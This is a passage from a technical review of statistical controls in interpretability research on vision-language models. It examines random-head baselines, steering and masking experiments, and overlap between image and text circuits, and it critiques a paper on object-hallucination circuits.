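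The number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 sets, a circuit that beats them all has $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, and a higher score cannot lower it further. This is just below 0.05, the usual threshold for a single test.

Kadir and Sonntag ran 12 tests and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. With 20 draws, the smallest possible corrected value is $12 \times 0.048 = 0.57$. To pass, the smallest p-value must be at most $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$, which requires at least 239 draws. They drew 250 for the two strongest sets. Both sets beat all 250, which gives $p = 1/251 \approx 0.0040$ and a corrected value of 0.048.

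Five other sets outperformed all 20 of their random sets. None of the five was significant after the correction, but with only 20 draws none could have been, so this isn't evidence against them.

The rank p-value can also be low when the effect is small. Kadir and Sonntag used 100 random sets on the grid of four photographs, where the score compares hiding the target cell with hiding another cell. One discovered set scored 0.381 and another 0.001, but both had $p = 0.010$. The second could score higher than every random set because hiding a cell from random heads did almost nothing.

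The p-value also doesn't measure whether the result would hold for other questions, since every set uses the same test items. One set's necessity score of 0.017 was higher than those of all 20 random sets, but its 95% interval over questions, −0.010 to 0.044, included zero. The rank should therefore be reported with the interval over test items.

### Twelve ways of finding visual heads

Kadir and Sonntag built their 12 sets by varying the choices in two published methods. The first, from *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026), looks for heads whose attention follows the comic panel the prompt asks about. The second, from Park and colleagues, looks for visual retrieval heads, which attend to the object a phrase describes.

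Both methods rank heads by their attention to a known target region. Over $N$ examples, the score of head $h$ is

$$s_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|S_n|}\sum_{t\in S_n} a_h(t, R_n),$$

where $R_n$ is the target region in example $n$, $S_n$ contains the tokens from which the researcher reads the attention, and $a_h(t, R_n)$ is the total attention that token $t$ gives to the region's image tokens. Each example was a strip of six pictures, with one picture as the target.

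They kept the top 100 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 attention heads in each of $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ settings, which varied the prompt, the tokens they read attention from, and the type of picture. The prompt either gave the picture's position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). They read attention from the last prompt token, the question's tokens or the generated answer. The pictures were comic panels or COCO photographs.

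| What changes | Shared heads out of 100, median and range |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96 to 99 |
| Pictures | 84 (78 to 91) |
| Type of prompt | 55 (35 to 79) |
| Tokens from which attention is read | 49 (36 to 79) |

The medians obscure how much the sets found from the last token differ from the others. Sets found from the question's tokens and from the answer shared 70 to 79 heads, while sets found from the last token shared only 36 to 51 with either. Changing the prompt replaced about a quarter of the heads when attention came from the question's tokens, but nearly two thirds when it came from the last token.

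The overlap between the heads selected by two methods should be compared with a random baseline that also accounts for layers. Two random sets of 100 heads from the whole model would share about nine ($100 \times 100/1152$), but two random sets of 100 from the same nine layers of 32 heads each would share about 35. An overlap of 35 heads could therefore mean only that both methods select heads from the same layers.

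### Masking separates the sets, but strong steering does not

The same 12 sets gave very different results under masking and steering. The steering score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads are made to attend to the correct cell of a two-by-two grid, minus its probability when they are made to attend to a wrong one. In the steering columns, the figure in brackets is the average score of 20 layer-matched random sets.

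| Prompt and source of attention | Masking, comics | Masking, COCO | Steering, comics | Steering, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 (−0.039) | 0.159 (0.092) |
| Position, question | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 (0.061) | 0.169 (−0.056) |
| Position, answer | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 (−0.079) | 0.073 (0.025) |
| Object, last token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 (0.303) | −0.132 (0.257) |
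| Object, question | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.148 (0.147) |
| Object, answer | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 (0.173) | 0.102 (0.084) |

Under masking, the two highest-scoring sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, while their 250 random sets averaged 0.002 and −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.007. No set found from the last token did better than its random sets. For object prompts, the set found from the question's tokens also beat all 20 random sets in Qwen3-VL-4B (0.054) and Qwen2-VL-7B (0.029). The failure of last-token sets was less consistent. On other benchmarks, one such set in Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.223, about the same as the other sets.

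Under steering, none of the 12 sets stood out from its layer-matched random sets (the lowest rank p-value was 0.14). Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and even those with the same number of heads in every layer differed by as much as 1.1. The random sets' attention to the image explained almost none of this variation.

A single random set is a poor baseline for steering because scores vary widely between random sets. Suppose a discovered set scores 0.15. A researcher whose random set scored −0.34 would report a large advantage, while one whose random set scored +0.84 would conclude that the method had found nothing. Testing more questions doesn't help, because it only measures that one random set's score more precisely.

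Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge that they drew only one random set for each test on other benchmarks. In one test, the random set reached 73% of the discovered set's steering score, but another draw could have given a very different percentage.

The evidence against specific steering is also mixed. Four of the 12 sets steered better than all 20 random sets matched on both layer and attention to the image. Kadir and Sonntag discount this because those random sets vary as widely as the others, but the rank already accounts for their spread. If steering were unrelated to how the heads were found, about 0.6 of the 12 sets would rank first by chance. The 12 sets share many heads, so four is less surprising than it would be if the tests were independent. None of the four passes the correction for 12 tests, but no set could have passed it with only 20 random sets for comparison.

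### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau present a set of attention heads as a way to control what a model describes. They found the heads by asking Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel of a six-panel strip in turn and recording how much each head attended from the last prompt token to that panel. The top 100 heads are mostly in layers 20 to 28. When the model later narrated a strip freely, their attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

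To steer the model, they forced these heads to attend to one panel and asked a general question about the strip. Another model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel the answer described. Across 3,000 combinations of strip and target panel, the answer matched the target 83.1% of the time. The rate was 14.6% with 100 random heads, and 0.9% with all 1,152 heads because the output became unusable.

Random heads stayed below 16% in runs with 5 to 200 heads, and between 7 and 16% across five wordings of the question. If the heads were redrawn for each run with a different number of heads, the comparison covers several random sets.

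The random sets matched the gaze heads only loosely, though. They came from layers 20 to 35, so about half of their heads would have been in layers 29 to 35, which contain few gaze heads. When the random heads came instead from the half of the model with the lowest gaze scores, they steered 38.6% of answers, and the gaze heads' lead shrank from 68.5 to 44.5 percentage points.

Results from two older methods of selecting image-attending heads suggest that matching on attention to the image would shrink the gap further. Under the same intervention, 100 heads with unusually high attention to the image reached 69.0%, and 100 heads with spatially concentrated attention reached 60.2%. These sets shared 43 and 26 heads, respectively, with the gaze set. With only ten heads per set and almost no overlap, the gaze heads reached 45.3%, compared with 10.0% for the high-attention heads and 24.3% for the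 spatially concentrated heads. The ten-head comparison is better evidence that following the requested panel matters, not just attending to the image.

The comparison with random heads was less favourable to gaze heads in some other models. In InternVL3.5-8B, 50 random heads steered 40.7% of answers and 50 gaze heads steered 36.0%. Gaze heads did better only in larger sets, with 62.7% against 31.0% at 140 heads. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the random sets scored 0.0% because steering them nearly always produced unusable text, so this result doesn't show whether random heads that leave the text intact could have redirected the answers.

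Kadir and Sonntag reproduced the gaze score exactly and got the same 100 heads, but their steering score on the photo grid was −0.003. This shows that the effect may not carry over to another task. It doesn't refute the result on comics, because Kadir and Sonntag used four photographs in a square and measured the probability of an answer letter, while Gandikota and Bau used strips and free text. To find out how unusual 83.1% is, someone would have to steer many layer-matched and attention-matched random sets of heads on the original comic strips.

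### Visual retrieval heads

Park and colleagues make a claim about necessity, so they mask heads instead of steering them. They compared eight ways of scoring heads and found that the choice of tokens mattered most. The best score used attention from the generated coordinates to the object's box. As few as 5 to 10 labelled examples gave nearly the same top 20 heads as 200 examples.

They then tested whether heads found by drawing boxes also mattered for other visual questions. They masked the same 20 retrieval heads in four models on seven benchmarks covering attributes, spatial relations, counting and mathematics. Accuracy fell by 9.4 to 41.3 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Masking 20 random heads instead produced changes ranging from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 3.4. The smallest loss from masking retrieval heads was about twice the largest loss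 from masking random heads.

Kadir and Sonntag criticise this study too for using only one random set, taken from outside the detected heads. The criticism seems less damaging here than for steering. In their own masking experiments, the results for random sets of 100 heads had a standard deviation of 0.007, so one draw would have been close to the average. Kadir and Sonntag used a different task and a mask that hid only the image, so the spread in Park and colleagues' experiments may be larger, but it would have to be much larger to explain a loss of 41 points. A bigger problem is that the random heads were not matched to the detected heads for attention to the image. 20 arbitrary heads probably attend to the image much less than 20 heads chosen for doing so.

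Park and colleagues also found the most necessary heads using attention from the generated answer, while Kadir and Sonntag found them using attention from the question's tokens. The tasks may explain this difference. A model that writes four coordinates can attend to the image again before each number, while a model that answers with one letter has to extract the image information it needs by the end of the prompt. If so, the best discovery score for one kind of answer may work poorly for another.

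### Weaker steering

Kadir and Sonntag used the same steering strength as the released code for gaze heads. Steering adds $\beta$ to a head's raw attention scores for the chosen region and subtracts $\beta$ from those for the rest of the image. This multiplies the weight of a token in the region by $e^{\beta}$ relative to text and by $e^{2\beta}$ relative to other image tokens. With $\beta = 3$, these factors are about 20 and 400, so the head's original scores still affect where it attends, whereas with $\beta = 10{,}000$ it attends only to the region.

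Strong steering therefore erases the differences that the discovery methods use to select heads. It also stops heads that normally attend to the question from doing so, which may be one reason random sets have such varied effects.

A pilot with weaker steering fits this explanation. It covered four of the 12 settings, with 200 questions and five random sets for each. The results at $\beta = 3$ were:

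| Setting | Discovered set | Average of random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Object prompt, question's tokens, comics | 0.869 | −0.103 |
| Object prompt, question's tokens, COCO | 0.789 | 0.204 |
| Position prompt, last token, comics | 0.308 | −0.134 |
| Position prompt, last token, COCO | 0.027 | 0.072 |

The first three beat all five of their random sets. With five draws the p-value can't fall below 1/6, so Kadir and Sonntag rightly call this result suggestive. Still, a score of 0.869 is far above any score the discovered sets achieved with strong steering, and the comparison would be worth repeating with 250 draws.

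Gandikota and Bau's own test of steering strength shows no such reversal on comics. Steering the gaze heads was much more accurate than steering random heads at every strength from 1 to 10,000, and accuracy was highest at 10,000. Strong steering may therefore be a problem for only some tasks, which is a reason to run the random sets at several strengths.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

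Some researchers intervene on a direction in the model's activations rather than on a set of heads. A steering vector is a direction that they add to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. They usually compute it by subtracting the average activations for one group of examples from the average for another.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied questions that a picture can't answer. They averaged the activations for questions a model had refused, subtracted the average for questions it had answered, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations while it processed 900 new questions. Across three models and seven versions of the instructions, the refusal rate rose by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points.

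They compared this vector with two controls at the same layer and strength. The first was a random vector of the same length, which tests whether any vector of that length would increase refusals. For the second, they shuffled the labels "refused" and "answered" within each category of question and recomputed the difference. The real vector increased refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than either control.

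The shuffled control is the more demanding of the two. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of only about 0.016 with any direction that the model uses, so adding it may do little. A shuffled difference comes from real activations. If these have covariance $\Sigma$ and the groups contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples, the covariance of the shuffled difference is approximately

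$$\Sigma\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right),$$

so it tends to point along directions in which the activations vary most. A push along these is more likely to affect the output.

Suresh and colleagues made only one vector of each kind per model and tested them under two versions of the instructions. They note that this isn't a null distribution. Even a thousand draws would not show whether the real vector reflects the picture or the question, because refused and answered questions could differ in wording within a category, and shuffling the labels would remove that difference along with any visual one.

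Experiments that remove a direction need an additional matched control. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a model's average text and image representations and removed this direction while the model solved problems posed in text. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on a navigation task and rose by 5.6 points on logical expressions.

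On average, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions contains only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. Zhang and colleagues therefore added random directions that remove as much as the real direction does. Removing the real direction hurt navigation 15.2 points more than logic, while the same difference for the matched directions averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6.

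Across their models, they tested between 5 and 101 random directions, and none had as large an effect as the real one. With five draws, that gives a rank p-value of 0.17, which is weak evidence. In one model, they report a result 262.5 standard deviations above the random average, which they say is so large because the random directions' effects hardly varied. Neither the rank p-value nor the distance in standard deviations is a good measure of effect size.

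### Models with random weights

Randomly chosen heads still come from a trained model, so a separate control replaces all the model's weights with random ones. This tests whether the architecture or the measurement method would produce the same result without training.

In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) applied this control to a common measure of how well models integrate images with text. The measure compares the vectors at image tokens with those at text tokens, layer by layer. Their similarity usually rises with depth, which many researchers take as a sign that the model is combining the two.

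In 13 models, Wang and colleagues replaced the image tokens with random vectors of the same length. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but the similarity scores barely changed. In models with random weights, noise did not produce the same high similarity, so the effect depends on training, not just the architecture.

They traced most of the similarity between image and text tokens to the MLPs, which process both with the same weights. Training gives these weights a few dominant output directions, and both kinds of token move towards those directions regardless of the tokens' content. Removing those directions lowered the similarity more than removing matched random ones.

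The random-weight control would have been misleading on its own. High similarity appears only after training, so a researcher could have taken it for a learned ability to integrate images and text, but the noise experiment shows that it doesn't require an image. A researcher can make the same mistake with a circuit. A component that favours "yes" on every question also comes from training and would be missing from an untrained model, even though it doesn't depend on the picture.

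An untrained model is most useful for checking the method. Some patching results follow from the architecture and appear with any weights, such as getting the donor's answer after patching every position. If a layer-by-layer curve looks much the same in trained and untrained models, the trained model's curve is weak evidence of a learned circuit. Random weights also don't necessarily erase the information in an image, so a probe on an untrained model may still tell a red ball from a blue one. If it can, a probe's success on the trained model shows only that the colour was present in the input.

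An untrained model can't serve as a baseline for faithfulness or necessity, because it can't do the task. Its full score and its fully ablated score are both close to chance, so the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is near zero. The model has no performance to lose when the researcher masks a head. Head 5 in layer 20 of an untrained model also doesn't correspond to the head with that number in the trained one.

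The language model before it was trained on images is a closer comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that removing Chameleon-7B's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching architecture, reduced navigation performance by only 2.0 points. In the text-only versions of Qwen, they found a selective effect of 18.5 to about 34 points, so visual training had strengthened something that was already there. The Qwen result is more informative, because a direction computed in one model may mean nothing in another, which could explain the small effect in LLaMA-7B.

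Visual retrieval heads may also predate visual training. Park and colleagues identified the top 20 heads in one VLM and masked the heads at the same layer and head positions in another. The two models shared a language model but had different vision encoders, projectors and training data. Accuracy at locating objects fell from 68.8% to 0.0% in Magma-8B and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B. The shared language model is the most likely reason the same heads matter in both. Masking these heads in the original language model, on a task that requires finding an item in a text, would test whether they did similar work before the model was trained on images.

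## Comparing the circuit with the one for the same task in text

A visual circuit can outperform every random set of heads even if many of its components would do the same work without an image. For instance, the components that produce the number when a VLM counts trees in a picture may also produce it when the model counts words in a list. To check for this, researchers describe the image's content in text, ask the same question, find the circuit for this text version and compare the two circuits. Components that appear only in the visual circuit are candidates for image processing. Components that work equally well in both versions may handle the question or the answer format.

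### Five tasks in two versions

Nikankin and colleagues made this comparison with five tasks:

| Task | Text version | Image version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A generated picture of such objects | How many of one kind are there? |
| Arithmetic | A typed calculation | The calculation printed on a white background | What is the result? |
| Spatial ordering | Four coloured objects, listed in order | A computer-drawn scene with four objects | What colour is, say, the third from the left? |
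| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph of one | Which sport, instrument or country? |
| Sentiment | A description of a scene | A picture generated from a description | Is the scene happy, sad or neutral? |

They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, which all insert image tokens into the text sequence. They found the circuits on 75% of the prompts and evaluated them on the other 25%, with the same mix of answers in both sets. They ranked attention heads and individual MLP neurons using attribution patching, with the gradient averaged over five points between the original input and a counterfactual one. For each model, task and version, they then kept the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%.

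They report that, on average, the text circuits contained 7% of the model's components and the visual circuits 15%. They expected this difference because their components are tied to token positions and images have more tokens. The sizes in their appendix average slightly less, about 5% and 13%. Eight of the 30 circuits contain exactly 20% of the components and none has a size between 10% and 20%, so the search may have skipped those sizes. Three of the eight have a faithfulness above 92%, which suggests that smaller circuits would have met the criterion.

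### Overlap compared with random circuits

To measure overlap, Nikankin and colleagues divide the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. This is the intersection over union, or IoU. Larger circuits share more components by chance, so they also compute the IoU of two random circuits of the same sizes and rescale:

$$\text{normalised IoU}=\frac{\text{IoU}-\text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1-\text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}.$$

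A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. Suppose a model has 1,000 components, the text circuit has 70, the visual circuit has 150, and they share 40. Random circuits of these sizes would share $70\times150/1000=10.5$ on average, so

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{40}{70+150-40}=0.222,\qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}\approx\frac{10.5}{70+150-10.5}=0.050,$$

and the normalised score is $(0.222-0.050)/(1-0.050)=0.18$.

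Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit into a data part (at the image or its text equivalent), a question part and an answer part (at the last token). They ignored positions in the data part, because no single word corresponds to a particular image patch. They scored heads and neurons separately and averaged the two scores, because there are far more neurons than heads. The overlap between the image and text circuits was close to zero for the data part, 12% for the question part and 38% for the answer part. They report an average overlap of 18% of components.

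The normalised IoU can be low even when the visual circuit contains most of the text circuit. In the example, the score is 0.18, although the visual circuit contains 40 of the text circuit's 70 components (57%). Even if it contained all 70, the score would be only 0.44, because the visual circuit would still have 80 other components. Papers should therefore report the share of each circuit that the other contains alongside the IoU.

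Matching the random circuits only by size can also make the overlap look too large. If both circuits in the example came from the same 300 components in the late layers, random circuits from those layers would share 35 components, and the normalised score would fall from 0.18 to 0.04. This matters most for the answer part, since information tends to reach the last token in late layers. A comparison with layer-matched random circuits would show how much of the 38% remains.

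### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Two circuits can contain different components that do the same work. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the text circuit's question part with the visual circuit's and measured the resulting circuit's faithfulness on text prompts. They did the reverse with the visual circuit and averaged the two results. They repeated this for the data and answer parts.

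The exchange changes only which components stay intact. The new components still process the current prompt, while those outside the modified circuit receive activations from a counterfactual prompt. Nikankin and colleagues rescale the resulting faithfulness so that 0 is the score when random components replace the exchanged part and 1 is the score of the original circuit.

Exchanging the question or answer parts of the circuits had little effect on faithfulness, even though the circuits shared few components in those parts. Exchanging the data parts reduced faithfulness to the random level. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the two versions differ mainly in how the model processes the data, and that different components perform equivalent functions at the later positions.

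Redundancy can explain this result. Suppose ten heads can copy the answer to the last token and any five are enough. If the first five score slightly higher on text prompts and the other five on image prompts, the two circuits will share none of these heads, but exchanging them won't reduce performance. The test shows that the exchanged components can perform the function when the others are disabled, but not that the intact model relies on them.

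Three further checks would make the test more informative:

- If random components do almost as well as the original part, there is almost nothing for the exchange to damage. The unscaled faithfulness values would reveal this.
- The visual circuits are larger, so a visual part might work in the text circuit when the reverse fails. The two directions should be reported separately.
- For the data part, the exchange makes the new components active at every data position. Applying the same change to a circuit's own data part would show whether ignoring positions already lowers faithfulness.

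Another of their experiments supports the conclusion about data processing. In later layers, activations at image tokens become more similar to those for the equivalent text, but this may happen too late for the question and answer positions to use them. Nikankin and colleagues therefore copied activations at the image tokens from later layers back into earlier ones. Accuracy on the image versions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap to the text versions. To test whether extra processing alone helps, they applied the same procedure to text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of the settings compared. The 4.6-point figure uses the best layers for each model and task, so selection may account for some of the gain.

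### How much two circuits for the same task overlap

A normalised IoU of 1 is an unrealistic target, because two searches for the same circuit can produce different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small text models for one task, copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, repeated searches using new prompts with words of similar frequency produced circuits with an average IoU of 0.385. Circuits for words of different frequencies had an average IoU of 0.366, so most of the apparent difference between frequencies also appeared between repeated searches.

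The circuits were largely interchangeable too. In the four larger models, the connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two different rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. Their tests distinguished the rules in the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used separate components, so the tests can detect different mechanisms when they exist.

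For a VLM, the overlap between repeated searches within each version could replace the 1 in the denominator of the normalised IoU. If it were 0.385 in the example above, the score would rise from 0.18 to

$$\frac{0.222-0.050}{0.385-0.050}=0.51.$$

Nikankin and colleagues report no such repeats. They also used different numbers of prompts for the text and image versions. For counting in Qwen2-VL, they had 1,524 text prompts but only 383 images, because they discarded generated pictures with the wrong number of objects. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that component scores vary from prompt to prompt even with exact patching, so a ranking from fewer prompts will generally be noisier. Its tests with exact patching covered only GPT-2 small on two text tasks.

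Measured overlap also depends on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found circuits for individual prompts in five text models and measured how much of each circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the circuits for the same task. The median was 88.6% with heads and whole MLP blocks as units, but 3.9% with individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues average an overlap score for heads with one for neurons, and the neuron score may be low for reasons unrelated to images. Reporting the two scores separately would show this.

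High overlap can also mislead, because a shared answer part might produce words for many tasks. In Li and Subramani's study, ablating another task's heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than ablating the task's own. To test this, the researcher could exchange the answer parts of visual counting and visual arithmetic, which both produce numbers. If that exchange also does no harm, the shared part isn't specific to counting.

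However, circuits with low overlap don't always share a function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found with different analytic choices, such as the ablation method and the prompt wording. At a fixed size, these circuits were more stable than random ones, but their functional results agreed little more than by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). Researchers therefore need to test whether two circuits are interchangeable, whatever their overlap.

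### Differences that resemble a difference between image and text

The text version of a task is often easier. Gemma-3 answered 76.1% of the text questions about spatial ordering correctly but only 46.0% of the image questions. A circuit found using prompts that the model often gets wrong may include components that cause errors. The usual remedy is to keep only items that the model answers correctly in both versions and to match the logit differences.

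Difficulty can't explain all of the results, though. Pixtral did better with images on counting (66.1% against 49.3%) and slightly better on spatial ordering (80.6% against 77.4%). The data parts still had almost no overlap in any model or task.

The two versions can also differ in content. For factual recall, there were 1,265 photographs but only 416 to 454 text prompts, depending on the model, because names had to fit a fixed token length. About two thirds of the photographs had no text counterpart. Restricting both searches to the same people and landmarks would remove this difference.

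The number of tokens can change which components a method selects, even when the task and input type stay the same. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* selected the heads that attend most from the question to the relevant evidence in inputs of different lengths. When the input grew from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, only 71% of the selected heads stayed the same for text evidence and 60% for image evidence. Heads selected at one length still mattered at the other, so this is another case where different selections share a function. The effect may be smaller in most circuit studies, where the input is a single picture and a question and is therefore far shorter.

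Wording can have an even larger effect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested whether GPT-2 small uses the same circuit for subject-verb agreement in differently worded prompts. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A single text description is therefore a weak baseline. Several paraphrases would show how much the text circuit varies with wording alone. Similarly, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* found that the route visual information takes for questions about an object's position depends on the source of the data.

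The text task also requires fewer steps. The description "green, yellow, yellow, cyan" already names the colours and lists the objects in order, so the model can answer by finding the third colour word. With the picture, it first has to recognise the colours and work out the order. These extra steps may explain some of the difference between the data parts.

A picture of the written description helps separate these factors. The researcher prints the description on a canvas of the same size as the photograph, which gives the same number of image tokens in most models, and compares three versions:

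| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Typed description and printed description | Wording and content | Whether the words arrive as text or as an image |
| Printed description and photograph | Image input and token count | Whether the image shows words or objects |
| Typed description and photograph | The facts and the question | Both of these, and usually the token count |

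*Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) uses the first comparison to measure what is lost when text is encoded visually. It gives one model a passage as text and a second model a picture of the same passage, with the same question and answer format. A circuit study should use one VLM for both versions. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic task has this form, while their other four tasks compare text with pictures of objects, scenes or people.

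Repeating the comparison with the text printed in an image can change the conclusion. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, retrieving printed text mainly involved the heads that also retrieve ordinary text. Some heads that look specific to text input may therefore respond to words in images too.

The measured overlap also depends on how researchers rank the heads. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), which traces answers to their sources in long documents, found more overlap between text and image heads when it ranked them by causal effect than by average attention. The ranking method matters even for images alone. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu et al., 2026) ranked the heads of four VLMs first by how often they attend most to the right image among several, then by how often a small trained retriever could identify that image from the head's output. The two top-100 lists shared only 35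 to 47 heads, depending on the model. A comparison between a visual and a text circuit should therefore use the same ranking method for both.

### Components specific to images may not combine image and text

Subtracting the text circuit from the visual one to isolate the multimodal circuit could remove the step that combines the image with the question, because the text version also has to combine its data with the question.

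The earlier toy model for the ball-and-cube task shows the problem. One component reads the picture, another reads the question, and a third multiplies their outputs. In the text version, the first component is replaced by one that reads a description such as "a red ball and a blue cube", and the other two stay the same.

| Component | In the visual circuit | In the text circuit | Activation contrast between data and question |
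|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the picture | Yes | No | 0 |
| Reads the description | No | Yes | 0 |
| Reads the question | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Multiplies the two | Yes | Yes | 4 |

Subtracting the text circuit leaves only the component that reads the picture, whose activation doesn't depend on the question. If parts were exchanged between these circuits, the data components would fail in the other version and the rest would work in both, which would also reproduce Nikankin and colleagues' pattern.

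The choice of counterfactuals limits what can be learned from the question part. In the arithmetic, factual recall and sentiment tasks, the original and counterfactual prompts ask the same question and differ only in the data. A component that responds only to the question has the same activation in both, so attribution patching gives it a score of zero. The "question part" for these tasks therefore contains components at the question's tokens whose activations depend on the picture or description. Their interchangeability is evidence that the model handles both kinds of data similarly at those positions, not that it uses the same components to understand the question.

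In counting and spatial ordering, the question can change along with the data, which confounds their effects. To find where the model combines the question with the data, the researcher would need to pair each of two pictures with each of two questions, do the same with two text descriptions, and compute the interaction contrast on each component's activation. A component with a nonzero contrast in both the image and text versions may combine the question with the data in either format, or it may pass on an answer that earlier components computed.

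## Four published circuits judged by their controls

This section applies the controls described so far to circuits from four papers published in 2026. Two of the papers study object hallucination, and two build graphs of learned features inside the same model. For each paper, the section examines whether the task needs both the image and the text, what the counterfactual was, where the researchers intervened, what random baseline they used, and which rival explanation remains.

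### Suppressing hallucinations or suppressing "yes"

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* looks for the components that make a model report objects that aren't in the picture. It covers five models from four families and uses the adversarial split of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. In that split, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

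For 1,000 questions per model, they added Gaussian noise to the image tokens and restored one component (a whole attention layer or MLP) at a time. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the tokens' own values. They then compared each component's effect on questions about absent objects that the model correctly answered "no" with its effect on those where the model hallucinated and answered "yes". Components with a larger effect on the correct answers form the "visual grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect on the hallucinations form the "hallucination pathway". Together the pathways contain 26 to 48 components per model, or 36 to 75% of its attention layers and MLPs, so these circuits are far from minimal.

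As a causal test, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the hallucination pathway by 0.25 or 0.5. The rate of false "yes" answers fell by 40 to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. Halving all 30 of LLaVA's hallucination components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they halved only the ten strongest. In three of the five models, they found little benefit on questions about attributes, and they don't present the method as a practical fix.

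The small loss of accuracy hides a larger change. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so the two reported figures determine how often the model correctly answered "yes":

$$\text{correct "yes" rate} = 2\times\text{accuracy} - (1-\text{false "yes" rate}).$$

For Llama-3.2-Vision before the intervention, this is $2\times0.848-(1-0.184)=0.880$. The same calculation for all five models gives:

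| Model | False "yes", before | False "yes", after | Correct "yes", before | Correct "yes", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% | 4.0% | 84.8% | 78.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% | 3.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% | 4.4% | 88.0% | 73.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% | 5.6% | 92.4% | 78.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% | 9.0% | 91.5% | 84.5% |

In every model, correct "yes" answers fell by at least as many points as false ones. A model that had only become more reluctant to say "yes" would show the same pattern. The researchers recognise this problem in another method they tested, which adds a direction to the activations. They describe one of its settings as over-correcting towards "no" because it lowered InternVL3-8B's correct "yes" rate from 92% to 73%, but their own scaling also lowered that rate, to 78%.

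The discovery procedure makes this explanation likely, because every correct answer in the comparison was "no" and every hallucination was "yes". A component that favours "yes" whatever the picture shows could therefore end up in the hallucination pathway. The tests on a second benchmark, AMBER, can't rule this out because they use only questions whose right answer is "no". In some models, however, the intervention helped much more with relations between objects than with attributes. This counts against a uniform push towards "no", which should have helped both equally. The researchers could settle this by computing the AUROC of the "yes" minus "no" logit difference for present against absent objects, since shifting every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged.

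In three of the models, the researchers scaled five random sets with the same number of components as the hallucination pathway. On average, this raised the false "yes" rate by 0.7 to 7.2 points, so the direction of the effect depends on which components they scale. But components that favour "yes" would also differ from random ones, so the random baseline doesn't rule out that the pathway's components simply favour "yes".

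The paper also claims a double dissociation, because setting the grounding pathway to zero reduced accuracy to chance in every model. But this compares complete removal of one pathway with partial suppression of the other. Halving the grounding pathway changed accuracy by no more than 2 points in any model. In InternVL3-14B, it even reduced the false "yes" rate from 20% to 8%, although with only 50 questions about absent objects. There was no random baseline for complete removal, which disables 11 to 29 whole layers or MLPs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest grounding component is the first layer's MLP, which also processes text, so generic damage could explain the drop to chance.

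Another main finding is that the grounding components "flip" during hallucination, from supporting the right answer to supporting the wrong one. Suppose the right answer's logit lead is 0 in the noised run, and restoring a component always moves that lead a quarter of the way to its clean value. The component then contributes +1 when the clean lead is +4, and −1 when the model hallucinates and the clean lead is −4. The researchers note that restoring a component pulls the output towards the clean run's answer, yet they infer from the flip that assumptions from language have taken over the grounding components. A component that passed on misleading visual evidence, such as a shadow shaped like a dog, would flip in the same way.

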